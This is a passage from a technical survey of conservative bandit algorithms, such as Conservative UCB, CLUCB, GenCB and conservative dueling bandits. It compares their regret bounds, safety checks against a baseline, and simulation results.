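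This argument doesn't depend on the details of the underlying algorithm. Yang and colleagues apply it to linear bandits and to environments with states by substituting a different C. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, which also cites the reduction, cautions that such a wrapper keeps its guarantee only when its assumptions about the constraint and the feedback hold.

### Proven bounds and measured costs

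The upper and lower bounds agree on how the price depends on α, μ0 and Δ0, but the proven constants are far too large to plan with. Take the running example with α = 0.1, n = 10,000, δ = 1/n and the simple confidence function ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ). Then L is about 76. In the sum over arms in Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues, the best arm contributes 1 and each of the three worse arms contributes 0.5, which makes 2.5 in total. The bound on the price is therefore

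$$\frac{2(K+1)\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}+\frac{6L}{\alpha\mu_0}\times 2.5\approx 20+22{,}900$$

Always playing the baseline gives a regret of only 1,000. The theorem allows about 230,000 fallbacks in a run of 10,000 rounds. The more elaborate confidence function lowers the bound to about 5,400, which is still useless at this length. With the simple function, the full regret bound falls below the regret of always playing the baseline only after about 380,000 rounds.

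Simulations give a better idea of how much regret the constraint adds in practice. Wu and colleagues ran the five-armed example with δ = 1/n and averaged about 4,000 runs for each point on their curves. In one set, they held n at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1. The regret of Conservative UCB rose as α approached zero, as the theory predicts. In the other set, they held α at 0.1 and increased n, and the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB.

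A version of the algorithm that had to estimate μ0 did only slightly worse than one that knew it. Part of that difference is unrelated to safety. It remained at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, because a learner that knows the baseline's mean doesn't need to spend rounds estimating it. BudgetFirst also knows μ0, but it wastes much of the run playing the baseline to build up its budget. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would not start exploring within 10,000 rounds if α were below 0.04.

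More recent experiments also found that the constraint adds far less regret than the proofs allow. In the pairwise-comparison problems of Deb and colleagues, two conservative learners had 1.39 and 2.69 times the regret of their unconstrained counterparts. Always playing the baseline led to 3.5 and 2.47 times the regret of the conservative learners. Deb and colleagues had tuned the width of the learners' confidence bounds on separate runs, so these figures apply to a well-tuned safety check rather than one that uses the constants from a proof.

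### Whether the price grows with the length of the run

The literature gives conflicting impressions of how the bound in Theorem 2 depends on n. The bound contains L = ψ(n), which grows with n. Kazerouni and colleagues contrast it with their own bound for rewards that depend on features of the actions, which they present as an improvement because the number of fallback rounds stays below a constant for every n. But an ICML reviewer complained that Theorem 2 reads as if the regret were bounded uniformly over all run lengths.

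The answer depends on how the learner chooses δ. If δ is fixed, the price of Conservative UCB doesn't grow indefinitely either. The confidence interval of an arm depends on how often the learner has played that arm, and the round number plays no part in it. L appears in the theorem only because the proof replaces ψ(T_i) by the larger ψ(n). Without this step, UCB can propose an inferior arm only while

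$$T_i \le \frac{4\,\psi(T_i)}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Since ψ grows only logarithmically, this inequality fails once T_i is large enough. With δ = 0.01 and the simple ψ, each of the worse arms in the running example is played at most about 6,500 times, whether the run lasts a hundred thousand rounds or a billion. The best arm's apparent shortfall has a fixed upper bound for the same reason, so the number of fallbacks does too, with probability at least 1−δ. The earlier algorithm already had this property, although Kazerouni and colleagues improved on the statement of the earlier theorem.

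A guarantee on expected regret requires the probability of failure, δ, to shrink as the run gets longer, so a fixed δ is not enough. With the usual choice of δ = 1/n, where n is the planned number of rounds, the intervals widen as n increases, and the regret added by the constraint grows with the logarithm of n. Du and colleagues point out that this also happens to the bound of Kazerouni and colleagues, which is independent of n only when δ is fixed. The growth is slow. For Conservative UCB with the simple ψ, L rises from 76 at 10,000 rounds to 113 at a million, so a run a hundred times as long raises the bound on the added regret by about half.

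Even this growth is avoidable. Du and colleagues check the constraint against the reward actually received, so their algorithm has no δ in its safety check. They bound its expected price by a quantity of order

$$\frac{H\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}\left[\log\frac{H}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}\right]^2$$

where H is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms. The dependence on α, μ0 and Δ0 is the same as in the lower bound of Yang and colleagues, apart from the logarithm, and n is absent. In simulations with 24 to 144 arms, the extra regret over unconstrained UCB stayed constant as the runs got longer. The ceiling can still be high, because H grows without limit as an inferior arm comes closer to the best one. But the constraint itself doesn't force a learner to keep paying for as long as it runs.

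### When only the final total counts

The proof of Theorem 9 only needs the constraint to hold after the last round. The same lower bound therefore applies to a learner that is allowed to fall behind the baseline for most of the run, as long as it catches up by the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that this more lenient rule does not improve the worst-case regret guarantee.

This seems odd, because being able to explore early is valuable in the running example. On the rough scale with α = 0.1, the shortfall from exploration peaks at 8.3 after 56 exploratory rounds and is gone after about 222 rounds. A learner constrained only on its final total can run up this deficit at once and make it up later by playing the best arm. It needs none of the 167 baseline rounds, so it avoids the added regret of 17. Yang and colleagues' derivation doesn't apply to such a learner, because the derivation relies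 on the constraint holding when the shortfall peaks.

The worst case is different because the learner has no guarantee that any arm is better than the baseline. If none is, later rewards can't make up for the losses from exploring, and the total loss has to stay within αμ0n under either rule. Because this is possible, the learner has to limit its trials, and a strict limit prevents it from finding a good arm when one exists.

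Wu and colleagues tested the lenient rule with Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore's paper. MOSS is a variant of UCB whose worst-case regret is of order √(nK), without UCB's logarithmic factor. The unbalanced version takes a regret target B_i for each arm and subtracts B_i/n from that arm's upper bound, so an arm with a larger target has to look better before the learner plays it. Lattimore proves that the regret is at most 252 times the targets, provided the targets lie on or above the frontier of achievable values.

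For the running example with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the targets Wu and colleagues chose are 143 for the baseline and 280 for each alternative. The corresponding deductions are 0.014 and 0.028, so the baseline's small advantage hardly affects the choice between arms. At α = 0.01, the targets are 40 and 1,000, with deductions of 0.004 and 0.1. The baseline's advantage is then 0.096, which cancels nearly all of the best arm's true advantage of 0.1.

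In Lattimore's simulations with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, the unbalanced algorithm had lower regret than ordinary MOSS when the best arm was one of the two with the lowest targets, and higher regret when the best arm was any of the other eight.

In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, Unbalanced MOSS had very low expected regret, partly because it could explore freely from the first round. But it broke the constraint in the early rounds, and it has no high-probability guarantee of satisfying the constraint even at the last round. It also requires μ0 in advance, because the targets depend on that value.

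## Contextual rewards: linear models, general models and pairwise comparisons

In the bandits described so far, each arm has its own unknown mean, and playing one arm gives the learner no information about the others. The learner therefore has to explore every arm separately, which is difficult when a conservative constraint limits how much reward it can give up. Treating arms separately also rules out using context. If Zonlex wanted to show different pages to different kinds of visitor, most combinations of visitor and page would come up too rarely for the learner to average their rewards. A model that links the rewards of different actions solves both problems, but the constraint then holds only if the model is right.

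### Linear rewards and the confidence ellipsoid

In a contextual linear bandit, every action on offer in round t comes with a feature vector φ, a list of d known numbers that might describe the visitor, the page and how the two fit together. The action's expected reward is the inner product of φ with a vector θ* of d unknown weights:

$$r = \langle\theta^*,\phi\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta^*_j\,\phi_j$$

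The features can change from round to round, but the weights stay the same. Given the features, the d weights determine the reward of every action, including those the learner has never tried. Regret now compares the learner with the best action in each round.

The learner estimates θ* by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Let θ̂ be the estimate after m plays with features φ_1, …, φ_m, and let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of the matrices φ_iφ_iᵀ. V measures how much evidence the learner has in each direction of the feature space. Under the same assumption about the noise as before, the true weights lie, in every round and with probability at least 1−δ, in the set

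$$\mathcal{C}=\left\{\theta:\ (\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}V(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2\right\},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+(m+1)D^2}{\delta}}+B$$

where D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature vectors and of θ*. This set is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. For a single action it gives the confidence interval

$$\langle\hat\theta,\phi\rangle\ \pm\ \beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}V^{-1}\phi}$$

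With four features, B = D = 1 and δ = 0.01, after 10,000 plays spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, the interval for any action with a feature vector of length 1 is ±0.17, regardless of the number of actions. If the same number of plays were split evenly among 100 unrelated arms, each arm would get 100, and the simple confidence function of Wu and colleagues would give an interval of about ±0.68.

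### One worst case for the whole history

Kazerouni and colleagues use the ellipsoid for both halves of their algorithm, conservative linear UCB (CLUCB). The proposal is the action with the highest reward that any parameter in the ellipsoid allows. For the safety check, let z be the sum of the feature vectors of all past exploratory plays, so that these plays have a total expected reward of ⟨θ*, z⟩. CLUCB plays the proposed action φ′ only if

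$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}}\langle\theta,\,z+\phi'\rangle+\sum_{\text{past fallbacks}}r_{b_i}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_{b_i}$$

where r_{b_i} is the known expected reward of the baseline's action in round i. Otherwise it plays the baseline's action.

The minimum uses one parameter for the whole history. A learner that valued each play at its own worst parameter would be more pessimistic, because different plays can have different worst parameters. Suppose the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 0.1 and the learner has made two plays, with features (1, 1) and (1, −1). The reward of (1, 1) is lowest when the second weight is low, and the reward of (1, −1) is lowest when that weight is high. Valuing the plays separately subtracts 0.14 from each estimated reward, or 0.28 in all, while valuing their sum, (2, 0), subtracts only 0.20. If the learner has spread m plays evenly over d perpendicular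 directions, valuing them separately subtracts about β√(dm) and valuing them jointly subtracts about β√m.

The check is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it ignores the assumption that expected rewards are never negative. Before any exploration, the set of credible parameters is a ball of radius B, so with B = 1 the check assigns a value of −1 to an untried action with a feature vector of length 1. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, CLUCB would play the baseline 29 times before its first trial, compared with nine times for a learner that values the trial at zero. Replacing a negative minimum with zero would be safe, since the total expected reward from exploratory plays cannot be negative.

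CLUCB also leaves its estimate unchanged after fallback rounds, so those rounds only build up the budget. Kazerouni and colleagues do this mainly to simplify the analysis, on the grounds that the baseline's rewards are already known.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the check to a learner that has only a forecast of the context. Their example is a system that recommends crops to a farmer before anyone knows the season's weather. The learner averages each crop's feature vector over the forecast and uses the average in both the ellipsoid and the check. In their analysis, uncertainty about the weather adds regret that grows with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds. The check protects only the farmer's expected profit given the forecasts, so several bad seasons in a row could still push the actual profit below the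 limit.

### How many fallback rounds CLUCB needs

The proof for CLUCB looks at the last fallback round, as the proof for Conservative UCB does. Suppose that n fallback rounds came before it, and let m be the number of exploratory plays, including the one the check has just rejected. Let r and Δ be lower bounds, valid in every round, on the baseline's reward and on its gap to the best action. The failed check implies that

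$$\alpha r\,n\ \le\ 8d(B+1)\sqrt{m}\,\log\frac{2D^2m}{\delta}\ -\ (\alpha r+\Delta)\,m$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the familiar curve C√m − (αr+Δ)m, with C proportional to d. The square-root term covers both the regret of optimistic choices and the amount by which the check undervalues them. The right-hand side has a maximum of order d²/(αr+Δ), and dividing by αr gives

$$n\ \le\ \frac{114\,d^2(B+1)^2}{\alpha r(\alpha r+\Delta)}\left[\log\frac{64\,d(B+1)D}{\sqrt{\delta}\,(\alpha r+\Delta)}\right]^2$$

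The paper's printed theorems do not quite agree with this. Theorem 5, on the number of fallback rounds, leaves out the division by αr. Theorem 6, on regret, includes it but divides by αr+Δ twice. The proof gives the order d²/(αr(αr+Δ)), which also matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound that Yang and colleagues' argument gives for linear rewards.

The bound depends on the number of unknown weights, d, but not on the number of actions. It is useless for predicting how many fallback rounds the learner will need, though. With d = 4, B = D = 1, δ = 0.01, r = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, it allows about 106 million.

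Context also changes what counts as a good baseline. Each fallback round adds at most Δ_h to the regret, where Δ_h is the baseline's largest gap in any round, while the denominator contains its smallest gap. If a baseline is perfect for half of the visitors and 0.2 worse than the best page for the other half, its average gap is 0.1. But with αr = 0.05, the bound on the regret added by the constraint is six times that for a baseline with a gap of 0.1 in every round. Some of this difference comes from the proof, which replaces the gap in each exploratory round with the smallest possible one.

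In the 100-arm simulation by Kazerouni and colleagues, each arm had four features, and each run lasted 40,000 rounds. The features and weights were drawn from normal distributions, restricted so that every arm had a positive mean. CLUCB played only the baseline at first, so its regret per round stayed flat. This phase was shorter for larger α. In the early rounds, CLUCB's regret per round was well below that of unconstrained linear UCB, which was trying some very poor arms. Later it was higher, but the gap shrank. CLUCB satisfied the constraint in all of the first 1,000 rounds at every α they tried. The arms' features never changed during a run, so the simulation tests how well the learner shares information between arms but not how well it handles changing contexts.

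A learner can also explore by chance instead of by optimism. Thompson sampling, which goes back to William R. Thompson's article of 1933, draws a random parameter from a normal distribution centred on the estimate and plays the action that would be best if the draw were correct. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits*, add a conservative check to it because Thompson sampling often does better than UCB in practice. Their bound on the price is of order

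$$\frac{d^3\,\Delta_h}{\alpha r(\alpha r+\Delta)}$$

up to logarithms, where CLUCB has d². The extra factor fits the shape of the curve, since the price grows with the square of C, and the proven regret of Thompson sampling can be as large as d^{3/2}√T instead of d√T. With ten features, the proven price is ten times as high. The bounds thus favour UCB, although practical experience without the constraint often points the other way.

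Moradipari and colleagues assume linear rewards too, but their stagewise constraint makes the learner test each action on its own.

### General models and regression oracles

If the rewards are not linear, no parameter in the ellipsoid describes them, so the worst parameter in it guarantees nothing. A neural network can fit many more reward functions, but it is hard to put a reliable confidence set around its predictions. In the worst case, the regret bound for the natural extension of UCB to neural networks grows linearly with the number of rounds. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) therefore avoids confidence sets. It uses costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost must stay below (1+α) times the baseline's.

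Their method relies on a regression oracle, an algorithm that predicts the cost of each action and then updates on the observed cost. They assume that the true cost function belongs to a chosen class and that, over m rounds, the oracle's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most a known amount Reg(m). They don't assume that any single prediction is accurate.

The learner turns the predictions into a choice by inverse gap weighting. With K actions, predicted costs ŷ_a and a lowest predicted cost of ŷ_min, it plays each action other than the apparent best with probability

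$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,(\hat y_a-\hat y_{\min})}$$

and the apparent best with the remaining probability. If the predictions for the five-armed running example were exact, γ = 100 would give the baseline a probability of 6.7%, each of the three worse arms 4% and the best arm 81%. As the learner explores, γ grows with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, and at γ = 1,000 the best arm's share is almost 98%.

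This learner has no lower bound for an individual action, so its safety check applies a single correction to the whole history. After m exploratory rounds, it accepts the proposed action if

$$\hat y_{\text{proposed}}+\sum_{\text{explored}}\sum_a p_{i,a}\hat y_{i,a}+\sum_{\text{fallbacks}}y_{b_i}+16\sqrt{m\left(\mathrm{Reg}(m)+\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}\right)}\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}y_{b_i}$$

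where y_{b_i} is the baseline's expected cost in round i. The square root covers the largest total amount by which the predictions could have been too low. Adding up the costs the learner actually observed would be simpler and also safe, but Deb and colleagues could not then control the number of fallback rounds. Du and colleagues do obtain such a bound for a check on realised reward, though only for the expected number of fallbacks.

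The regret bound again has two terms. Exploration contributes regret of order √(KT·Reg(T)), and the constraint adds

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\left(\mathrm{Reg}(T)+\log(8/\delta)\right)}{\alpha y(\alpha y+\Delta)}\right)$$

where y is a lower bound on the baseline's cost. The denominator has the same form as CLUCB's, but the price now grows with the oracle's error. For a neural network that learns by gradient descent, Deb and colleagues show that Reg(T) grows with log T, provided the network is wide enough and a matrix built from its gradients is positive definite. This holds if no two contexts coincide.

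They also give a version whose exploration regret grows with √L* instead of √T, where L* is the best policy's total loss. This helps when a nearly perfect policy exists. If the best action's loss is 0.01 per round, L* is only 50 after 5,000 rounds.

Their experiments use these costs. They turned six public classification data sets into bandit problems of 5,000 rounds. In each round the learner picks a class, with a cost of 0.01 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and it is not told the correct class after a mistake. The baseline always picks the same class. Both neural algorithms had lower regret than the linear method of Kazerouni and colleagues on all six data sets, and they satisfied the constraint, which their unconstrained versions sometimes violated.

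These results are better evidence for the neural model than for how much the constraint adds to regret. A baseline that ignores its input is easy to beat. With ten equally common classes, its expected loss would be about 0.9 per round, so one correct classification would save as much as ten fallback rounds at α = 0.1. The main regret comparison is with another conservative algorithm, so it doesn't separate the constraint's effect from the model's. The experiments also left out the random perturbations of the network that the theorem requires, because the network performed almost as well without them.

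The proven correction would be far too large for runs of this length. With ten classes, δ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and Reg = 1, the smallest error the theorem allows, it would require about 5,000 fallback rounds, the length of the whole experiment, even if every prediction were exact and every exploratory choice correct.

### What comparisons leave unknown

The oracle and the ellipsoid both learn from numerical rewards. People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate either of them, and developers commonly fine-tune language models on such judgements. In a dueling bandit, such choices between two displayed items are the learner's only feedback. The conservative version by Deb and colleagues uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which every item x has a utility f(x) and

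$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\sigma\big(f(x)-f(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of utility. A constraint defined as a fraction of the baseline's utility would therefore have no fixed meaning. If the baseline has a utility of 1 and another item has 0.9, that item is worth 90% of the baseline. Adding 1 to both utilities raises this to 95%, although users choose exactly as before.

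Deb and colleagues instead give each item a score, its probability of beating the best item on offer in that round. The best item has a score of ½ by definition, an item whose utility is lower by 0.5 has a score of 0.38, and one whose utility is lower by 1 has a score of 0.27. A pair's score is that of its better item, and the running total of these scores must be at least (1−α) times the baseline's total. The learner can therefore show a very poor item in every round as long as the other item is good enough. Its regret, however, depends on the average utility of the two items.

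CLUCB's check can fail badly in this setting, even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. Deb and colleagues prove this with a two-feature example for α = 0.1. Every item has features (1, u), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the true weights are (0.5, 0.225). Each round offers two items, and the baseline is the one with the lower u. The first feature is the same for all items, so it cancels in every comparison, and the data fit the weights (0, 0.225) as well as the true ones. The weights (0, 0.225) therefore stay in the confidence set permanently.

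Under the false weights, an exploratory play is worth at most 0.225, but the constraint requires at least 0.45 per round. The copied check therefore makes the learner play the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long the run is, and with high probability the regret grows by at least 0.0014 per round. This caution is unnecessary, because the baseline is always the worse of the two items and every possible pair satisfies the constraint.

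The result applies to the unchanged check, and absolute utilities can still be useful. If the learner knows the baseline's utility, it can write an item's utility as the baseline's utility plus the difference between the two. The shared feature then cancels, and the worst case involves only what the learner can find out from comparisons. Similarly, in Cheng's simulations with numerical rewards, comparing the learner's reward directly with the baseline's removed most of the fallback rounds.

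### Fallback rounds that teach the learner something

For linear utilities, Deb and colleagues propose MaxInP-BC, an algorithm that needs no absolute utilities. It builds an ellipsoid from the differences between the feature vectors of displayed items, then proceeds as follows in each round.

1. It discards every item that is certainly worse than some other item on offer.
2. Among the remaining items, it proposes the pair whose difference in utility is the most uncertain. Let w be the uncertainty of this difference, measured by the ellipsoid's matrix V as before.
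3. It computes c = 2βw, capped at the largest difference that can occur between two items. If the ellipsoid is correct, every remaining item is within c of the best one.
4. It credits the proposed pair with a score of at least ½ − c/4 and displays it if the safety budget stays at or above zero. Otherwise it falls back.

Step 3 works because the best item always survives step 1. The proposed pair is the most uncertain pair of survivors, so the uncertainty in the difference between the best item and any other survivor is at most w. The best item's score is ½ whichever item it is, so step 4 can use that value without identifying the best item.

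In a numerical bandit, the learner falls back by playing the baseline. With pairwise comparisons, it can fall back on any pair that includes the baseline, because a pair is scored by its better item. Pairing the baseline with itself would be safe too, but the user's choice would then be a coin flip and the learner would gain no information. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the surviving item whose difference from it is most uncertain.

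This choice guarantees useful information. By the triangle inequality, the uncertainty w between the two rejected items is at most the sum of their uncertainties relative to the baseline, so at least one of those uncertainties is w/2 or more. The fallback comparison is therefore at least half as uncertain as the rejected one. Fallback rounds help to shrink c, and once c is at most 2α, a proposal passes the check regardless of the budget.

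Unlike Conservative UCB and CLUCB, MaxInP-BC never revalues a past play. It enters each pair's credit in the budget once, using the value of c in that round. The number of fallbacks stays finite anyway because the learner gains information in every kind of round. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm satisfies the constraint in all rounds, and its regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa}+\frac{\Delta_h\,d^2}{\kappa^2\alpha^2 s^2}$$

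up to logarithms, where s is a lower bound on the baseline's score. The factor κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in utility. If these never exceed 1, then 1/κ² is about 26, but if they can reach 4, it is about 3,200. Users almost always prefer the better of two very unequal items, so the outcome of such a comparison carries little information.

When the constraint is strict (small α) and the baseline has a clear gap, the regret that the constraint adds to CLUCB grows like 1/α, because good exploratory plays help to fill the budget. Here it grows like 1/α², because the proof does not use the best item's advantage over the baseline. Lower bounds for conservative dueling bandits are an open problem, so the difference may come from the proof rather than the feedback.

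For general utility functions, Deb and colleagues' algorithm BTIGW-BC combines a regression oracle for comparisons with inverse gap weighting. An accurate oracle is not enough for safety. Suppose the learner keeps showing two equally poor items, each with a score of 0.25, while the baseline has a score of 0.4. Users choose between the two at random, and a model that rates both items as highly as the baseline predicts the choice probabilities exactly. With α = 0.25, the constraint requires a score of at least 0.3, so the learner would keep breaking it even though its predictions are accurate.

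BTIGW-BC avoids this by linking the check to how the learner picks its pairs. Inverse gap weighting guarantees that total regret stays below a known bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and the learner explores only if its accumulated credits are at least a quarter of that bound. In a fallback round, it shows the baseline next to an item drawn by inverse gap weighting, and the oracle also learns from that comparison.

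Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms over 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems each. The linear problems had 50 items with ten features, α = 0.05, and 14% of the items beat the baseline. The unconstrained learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's on average and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's average never fell below 99.1%. In the general problems, with α = 0.02, the unconstrained learner started at 86.2% and took about 190 rounds to reach the required 98%, while BTIGW-BC's average never fell below 101.4%.

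The conservative learners thus left most or all of their allowance unused on average, although they had more regret than the unconstrained learners. MaxInP-BC did so even with its ellipsoid tuned to a twentieth of the proven radius. The extra regret was largest when the constraint was tight. In the general problems, BTIGW-BC matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart when α was at least 0.05 or when each round offered only ten items.

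## Less pessimistic safety checks

In the pairwise-comparison experiments of Deb and colleagues, the conservative learners left most or all of their permitted loss unused. This can happen when a learner's safety check is much stricter than the constraint itself. Garcelon and colleagues measured the effect by simulating an oracle version of Conservative UCB that checks the budget using the true means, so it falls back to the baseline only when the proposed arm would break the constraint. The oracle's regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, while ordinary Conservative UCB had much higher regret. Nearly all of the added regret in that simulation therefore came from loose confidence bounds rather than the constraint.

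The running example shows how loose the bounds are. Suppose the learner has played each of the four alternatives 100 times, and each arm's average equals its true mean. These 400 plays have earned 180, exactly what the constraint requires for 400 rounds. With δ = 0.01 and the elaborate confidence function of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB counts only 40 of that 180. The learner needs 2,800 baseline rounds to make up the other 140, while the oracle needs none. Part of the difference arises because the confidence function allows for more noise than rewards between 0 and 1 can have. Intervals half as wide would be enough for such rewards, but the learner would still need 1,400 baseline rounds to make up a shortfall of 70.

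### Counting the reward actually received

A learner that promises to keep its actual takings above the limit doesn't need to estimate what its past plays were worth, because it has already received the rewards. Du and colleagues build their algorithm, GenCB, on this idea. Before round t, let S be the total reward from exploratory plays and N₀ the number of baseline plays. GenCB explores if

$$S+\mu_0N_0\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

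and otherwise plays the baseline. The right-hand side is the total the constraint demands by the end of round t, while the left-hand side contains only the takings before it. The learner therefore allows for the possibility that the next play pays nothing, and this is the only pessimistic assumption in the check.

The constraint then holds with certainty, by induction. In round 1 the learner has no reward yet, so the check fails and the learner plays the baseline, whose reward of μ0 meets the constraint. Now suppose the constraint held after round t−1. If the check passes in round t, the total reward so far already meets the new requirement, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't reduce that total. If the check fails, the baseline adds μ0 to the total, while the requirement rises by only (1−α)μ0. The argument doesn't use the arms' averages, a confidence interval or a model of the rewards, so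 a mistaken model can increase regret but can't cause a violation of the constraint. Wu and colleagues had already used a check of the same form for adversarial rewards.

GenCB starts no faster than Conservative UCB. In the running example, both play the baseline nine times before their first trial of an alternative. They differ after that. Suppose every alternative gives a reward of 1 or 0, such as a click or no click. If the first trial returns 1, GenCB can make two more trials even if both return 0. If the first trial returns 0, GenCB must play the baseline nine more times before the next one. Under Conservative UCB, a successful first trial would not bring the next trial any sooner, because the arm's lower bound would still be zero.

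After 100 plays of each alternative, the total reward would typically be within about 10 of its expected value of 180. A shortfall of 10 takes 200 baseline rounds to cover, compared with the 2,800 required by Conservative UCB.

GenCB guarantees that the total reward it collects never falls below the limit. After a lucky start, it may play enough arms with low means that the sum of the means falls below the limit in a particular run. Averaged over runs, however, this sum equals the total reward collected, so GenCB also satisfies the cumulative constraint in expectation, without the small adjustment to α that Wu and colleagues needed for their version.

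### Why the added regret stops growing

The regret analysis again looks at the last fallback round, τ. Let m be the number of exploratory plays up to then, including the one that the check has just rejected. Rearranging the failed check and taking expectations gives, up to a constant,

$$\alpha\mu_0\,N_0\ <\ R_m+2\sqrt{m\log\tau}-(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)\,m$$

R_m is the regret of the underlying bandit algorithm over m plays. The square-root term bounds how far the total reward can fall below the sum of the means by chance. R_m and the square-root term both grow more slowly than m, so the last term eventually outweighs them, as in the proofs for Conservative UCB and CLUCB. The logarithm contains τ, which depends on N₀, but a logarithm of N₀ on the right grows more slowly than N₀ on the left, so the expected number of baseline plays is bounded.

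This inequality does not include the planned length of the run, because the safety check has no δ and the UCB rule inside GenCB sets its confidence bounds from the number of exploratory plays so far. As with the earlier algorithms, the proven upper bound is far too high to be useful in practice. For the running example, it is about 5 billion baseline plays.

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues used 24, 72 or 144 arms with rewards of 0 or 1, mean rewards spread evenly from 0.8 down to 0.2, and a baseline whose reward was always 0.7. With 24 arms, only four were better than the baseline. They set α to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 and ran each algorithm 50 times. Unconstrained UCB violated the constraint in the early rounds, while GenCB and Conservative UCB both stayed close to the baseline or did better. GenCB played the baseline less often than Conservative UCB and had significantly lower regret.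 The same pattern appeared with linear rewards and in problems where the learner picks several items at once. The comparison favours GenCB in one respect, because the two algorithms have different guarantees and only Conservative UCB has to allow for the difference between the reward received and the expected reward.

An investor may also want to limit how much returns fluctuate. For this case, Du and colleagues score each arm by ρμ − σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its reward and ρ is the weight on the mean. The learner's own score must stay above (1−α) times the baseline's. Switching between arms with different means adds variance even if each arm always pays the same, so playing the baseline no longer always improves the budget. Their guarantee requires αρμ0 to exceed 2, where μ0 is the baseline's mean reward. With μ0 = 0.7 and α = 0.1, ρ must exceed about 29. They tested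 ρ = 10 as well, but that is too small at every α they used, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

These algorithms all refill their budget by playing the baseline. In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner searches for good arms under a limit on realised loss against a baseline it can never play, so only a good arm can refill its budget. The number of plays is also capped, because the learner could otherwise use a good arm's rewards to keep sampling forever.

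### A single allowance for bad luck

A learner that has to guarantee expected reward can still make use of its takings if it allows for luck. Garcelon and colleagues do this by subtracting one correction from the total reward of all exploratory plays. For m plays with noise level σ, the correction is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2mL}+\tfrac{2}{3}L,\qquad L=\log\frac{3m^2}{\delta}$$

Only the proposed action still gets its own lower confidence bound, and the learner replaces this bound with zero if it is negative.

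Conservative UCB adds up the errors of separate intervals, as if every arm's average overstated its mean at once. In a total, underestimates on some arms partly offset overestimates on others. The benefit of using a single correction for the total depends on the number of arms. For the 400 plays above, with σ = 1, the single correction is 131, only slightly less than the 140 that Conservative UCB subtracts. With ten alternatives and 100 plays of each, the single correction is about 211, while the separate intervals can subtract up to 365. Garcelon and colleagues note that they can't prove their check is always tighter.

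In the ten-armed simulations described earlier, the tighter check alone reduced regret by 43%, compared with 12% from letting the learner choose among all safe arms. Together, the two changes reduced regret by more than 51%, bringing it much closer to the oracle's.

With linear rewards, the ranking reversed on the least favourable problem, where the wider choice of arms accounted for the improvement and the tighter check made little difference. The wider choice did at least as well as the oracle, which always correctly identifies whether UCB's first choice is safe but can't use a second choice. Averaged over all 70 linear problems, the tighter check helped too.

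Garcelon and colleagues also tested the algorithm on the Jester data set of joke ratings. They used 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke by 35 features. The learner had to find out what a new user liked, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, the algorithm's regret was less than half that of CLUCB. The users' average ratings came from real data, but the simulation added the noise and let the learner show the same user the same jokes thousands of times.

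The proven improvement is smaller. The leading constant in the bound on the number of baseline rounds falls from 114 to 48, but the bound's order stays the same.

### Checking only at set times

A manager may review revenue once a month and not care about every single visitor. Garcelon and colleagues therefore study a constraint that applies only at checkpoints, spaced T rounds apart. Between checkpoints the learner may fall behind, provided it can still catch up in time by playing the baseline. If the next checkpoint is round c, an action is safe in round t when

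$$\text{estimated return, including this round}\ +\ \alpha\mu_0(c-t)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

The new term, αμ0(c−t), is the budget that the remaining rounds could add if the learner spent all of them on the baseline.

With checkpoints every 1,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the learner in the running example can explore freely for the first 100 rounds. Even if those rounds earned nothing, 900 baseline rounds would earn 450, exactly what the constraint requires. An A/B test on 10% of traffic also allows 100 trials per 1,000 visitors, but it spreads them out. With checkpoints, the learner can run all 100 trials at the start and use what it learns in the other 900 rounds.

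On the rough scale used earlier for the price of the constraint, where unavoidable regret is C√m after m exploratory rounds, a learner that knew its shortfall exactly would need no baseline rounds at all once the spacing reached

$$T=\frac{C^2}{4\,\alpha\mu_0\,\Delta_0}$$

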